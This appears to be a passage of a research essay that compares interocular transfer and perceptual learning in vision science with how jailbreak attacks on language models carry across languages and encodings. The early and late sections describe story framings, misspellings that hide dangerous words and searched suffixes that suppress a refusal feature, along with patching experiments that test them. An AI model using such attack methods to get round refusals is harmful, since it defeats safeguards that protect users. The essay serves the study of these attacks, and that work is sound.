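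Several mechanisms can produce the same pattern of successes and failures, so the experimenter should also test the suspected feature directly. They can first run patching experiments with harmless translations to find the layers at which the two languages share meaning. Before examining the attack, they write down which layer and feature they expect the story to act through.

Which intervention to use depends on what the attack does to the feature. If the story works by activating a feature for fiction, removing that feature should make the attack fail in both languages. But if the story works by suppressing a feature that leads to refusal, removing that feature would make the model comply with or without the story, so the experimenter should instead restore it to the value it has for the same request without the story. The rate of harmful answers should then fall back towards 5% in English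 and 20% in Swahili.

This test is too easy to pass near the model's output, because restoring a general refusal signal there can stop many kinds of attack. The experimenter should therefore include an attack expected to work differently, such as a misspelling that hides a dangerous word. If restoring the suspected feature stops the story attack but not the misspelling, the feature is specific to the story. Changing a random direction by the same amount would check whether the intervention stops attacks only by disrupting the model.

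### Transfer between the eyes

Vision scientists have drawn similar inferences from transfer for decades. After someone looks at tilted stripes for a few minutes, vertical stripes seem to lean slightly the other way. This after-effect can appear even if the person views the tilted stripes with one eye and the vertical ones with the other. As *Adaptation-Induced Blindness Is Orientation-Tuned and Monocular* (2017) explains, the first neurons that respond to both eyes are in the primary visual cortex (V1). An after-effect that transfers between the eyes would therefore seem to arise in V1 or at a later stage of visual processing.

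Movshon, Chambers and Blakemore (1972), in *Interocular transfer in normal humans, and those who lack stereopsis*, treated the amount of transfer as a measure of how many neurons respond to both eyes. After one eye had viewed tilted stripes, the after-effect in the other eye averaged 70% of its size in the first eye for eight people with normal vision, but 12% for four people with a history of squint and no stereoscopic depth vision. Within one eye, the after-effects were about as strong in both groups. Kittens raised with an artificial squint lose most of the neurons that respond to both eyes. If people with a squint have a similar loss, as the researchers had to assume, the comparison resembles an experiment that removes the suspected feature.

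The direction of transfer mattered too. In all eight people with normal vision, the after-effect transferred better from the dominant eye to the other eye than in reverse. One person without depth vision had 100% transfer in one direction and 12% in the other, so the average of 56% would describe neither direction well.

Transfer might also have a less interesting cause, which is that the tired eye keeps sending altered signals to the brain, where they mix with signals from the other eye. Meyer (1974), in *Pressure blindness and the interocular transfer of size aftereffects*, tested this with an after-effect that changes how wide stripes look. Twelve women looked at stripes with the left eye, then pressed on that eye until its vision faded and judged new stripes with the right. They reported the after-effect on 17 of 24 trials with the pressure and 18 of 24 without it, so the transfer hardly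 depended on continued signals from the left eye.

The method can also make an apparent transfer disappear. Meyer describes an earlier experiment in which a red after-image in one eye changed the colour of a green disk seen by the other, and pressing on the first eye removed the change. Both effects had seemed to transfer between the eyes, but only one remained when researchers blocked the signal from the first eye.

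Later work raised doubts about the reported transfer rates. Staring at high-contrast stripes makes faint ones harder to see, and textbooks say about 60% of this effect transfers between the eyes. In many of the older studies, participants adjusted the contrast until they could just see the stripes, so the result depended partly on how certain they wanted to be. Baker and Meese (2012), in *Interocular transfer of spatial adaptation is weak at low spatial frequencies*, instead asked nine people which of two brief intervals contained the stripes. Average transfer was only 15%. The effect was strong in the adapted eye, so weak adaptation can't explain the low transfer.

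Besides using a different method of judging, Baker and Meese used broader stripes than most earlier studies, and these showed little or no transfer. But even with the finest stripes, transfer averaged only about 35%.

Better measurement didn't lower every estimate of transfer. In *Unbiased measures of interocular transfer of motion adaptation*, Vilidaitė and Baker (2015) used a method designed to reduce bias in judgements of illusory motion and found 65% transfer on average, close to the mean of 67% across 17 earlier studies. Complex patterns such as spirals averaged 51%, compared with 86% for simple motion. This was surprising because complex patterns should depend more on later brain areas, where neurons presumably all respond to both eyes, and so should transfer best. Only four people took part, including the two researchers, who concluded that adaptation is too poorly understood to support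 firm inferences about how the brain combines the eyes' signals.

### Practice that doesn't transfer

Research on perceptual learning relied more on failures to transfer. After thousands of practice trials, people become much better at fine visual judgements, such as whether two lines are exactly aligned (a vernier task). The improvement often largely disappears if the lines move to another part of the visual field, change orientation or are shown to the other eye. Neurons in V1 respond to particular places and orientations, so many researchers concluded that practice had changed V1 or other early visual areas.

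Mollon and Danilova (1996), in *Three remarks on perceptual learning*, showed that this doesn't follow, because the learning could take place late in the brain and still be specific to one small patch of the eye. Light-sensitive cells are arranged slightly irregularly, and a vernier task can involve offsets smaller than one cell. A person must therefore learn which pattern of signals from those particular cells means "left" and which means "right". Wherever in the brain this learning takes place, it doesn't help at another location, where the cells are arranged differently.

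Dosher and Lu made a quantitative version of this argument in *Perceptual learning reflects external noise filtering and internal noise reduction* (1998). Four people each judged which way a faint striped patch leaned in 14,400 trials with varying amounts of visual noise. Practice reduced the contrast they needed by a factor of about 2.8 at every level of noise. A model could reproduce this by changing only how much the final decision relied on each of the brain's existing channels, which are groups of neurons tuned to particular patterns. Because the channels are tied to locations, the learning is too. Dosher and Lu could not rule out that practice also changes the channels.

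A stronger challenge came in 2008, when Xiao and colleagues reported that improvement which had seemed tied to one location could transfer to another after people practised a different task there. *Prolonged Training at Threshold Promotes Robust Retinotopic Specificity in Perceptual Learning* (Hung and Seitz, 2014) reproduced this "double training" effect and a variant in which people practise both tasks at the same location. In the variant, six people improved on a vernier task by 33.5% where they had practised and by 24.5% at a new location.

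Hung and Seitz then changed only how they adjusted the difficulty, so that another six people spent more of their practice at the limit of what they could see. Those people improved by 34.7% at the trained location and by −1.0% at the new one. The groups were small and the estimates of transfer uncertain, but the sequential version of double training gave a similar contrast. This closely resembles overfitting to the source, since both kinds of practice worked equally well at the trained location and differed only in how much improvement carried over to the new one.

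*Bottom-up and top-down influences at untrained conditions determine perceptual learning specificity* (2016) suggests one reason transfer can fail. Concentrating on one location may suppress signals from others, so a general skill could exist without being connected to a new location, much as the refusal mechanism seems to go largely unused in Bashkir and Tajik. Alternating between two tasks may avoid suppressing signals from other locations.

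Double training can also make partial transfer complete. In *A supramodal and conceptual representation of subsecond time revealed with perceptual learning* (2022), practice at judging short time intervals by ear improved the same judgement by eye about 60% as much as direct visual practice did. When eight new people practised both the listening task and an unrelated visual task with the same interval, their judgement by eye improved at least as much as it did with direct practice, so the original 60% did not measure how much hearing and vision have in common.

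### Crossed designs in people

Vision researchers have also tested combinations of the factors they thought might limit transfer. Webb, Roach and McGraw (2007), in *Perceptual Learning in the Absence of Task or Stimulus Specificity*, trained each of 24 people on one of two tasks, with three elements arranged either vertically or horizontally. In one task they judged whether the elements were aligned, and in the other whether the middle one was halfway between the others. Everyone took tests on all four combinations of task and arrangement before and after training.

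Learning could transfer even when both the task and the arrangement changed, if the judgement used the same spatial axis. For example, judging whether the middle element of a vertical row is out of line and judging whether the middle element of a horizontal row is off-centre both require noticing a shift to the left or right. The researchers had crossed task with arrangement, but transfer depended on the axis. An attack could likewise work in the cell where both encoding and meaning have changed, because the two versions share something the experimenter overlooked.

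In *An integrated reweighting theory of perceptual learning* (Dosher, Jeter and colleagues, 2013), people practised judging the orientation of a striped patch for eight blocks of trials. The researchers then changed the patch's position, orientation or both, depending on the group. In noisy images, the earlier practice was equivalent to about 6.0 blocks after a change of position, 0.6 after a change of orientation and 2.5 after a change of both. If practice had altered only early neurons tied to one place and orientation, almost nothing should have transferred in any group. Dosher and colleagues therefore added representations that don't depend on location to their theory.

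Changing both orientation and position led to more transfer than changing orientation alone. The proposed explanation is that what people had learned about the old orientation interfered with learning the new one, and that this interference was weaker at a new position. So we can't assume that transfer always declines as two conditions become less alike.

### How far the comparison with networks goes

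Mollon and Danilova's argument applies at least as well to attacks. When a program searches for a nonsense suffix, the model's weights stay fixed and all the learning happens in the search. Even a suffix that acts on the refusal direction may fail in another script because the search fitted it to one language's tokens, so the failure doesn't show that the attack acts in an early layer.

After-effects also resemble attacks in that both start with an input that changes how a system responds without teaching it a new task. But an after-effect continues after the input is gone, whereas an attack on a model usually has to stay in the prompt or image.

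Vision researchers knew from recordings in animals that signals from the two eyes first meet in V1. In a language model, English and Swahili pass through all the same layers, so researchers have to measure where their representations become similar. Models that read both images and text are a closer match to the two eyes, because images and text enter by separate routes and meet at a known point.

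Networks are much easier to experiment on than people. Pressing on an eye blocks all the signals it sends, while patching can replace the activations at a single layer and token. An experimenter can also return a network to the same state before every trial, so all four versions of an attack can be tested on the same model. People keep what they learn, so Hung and Seitz had to compare separate groups.
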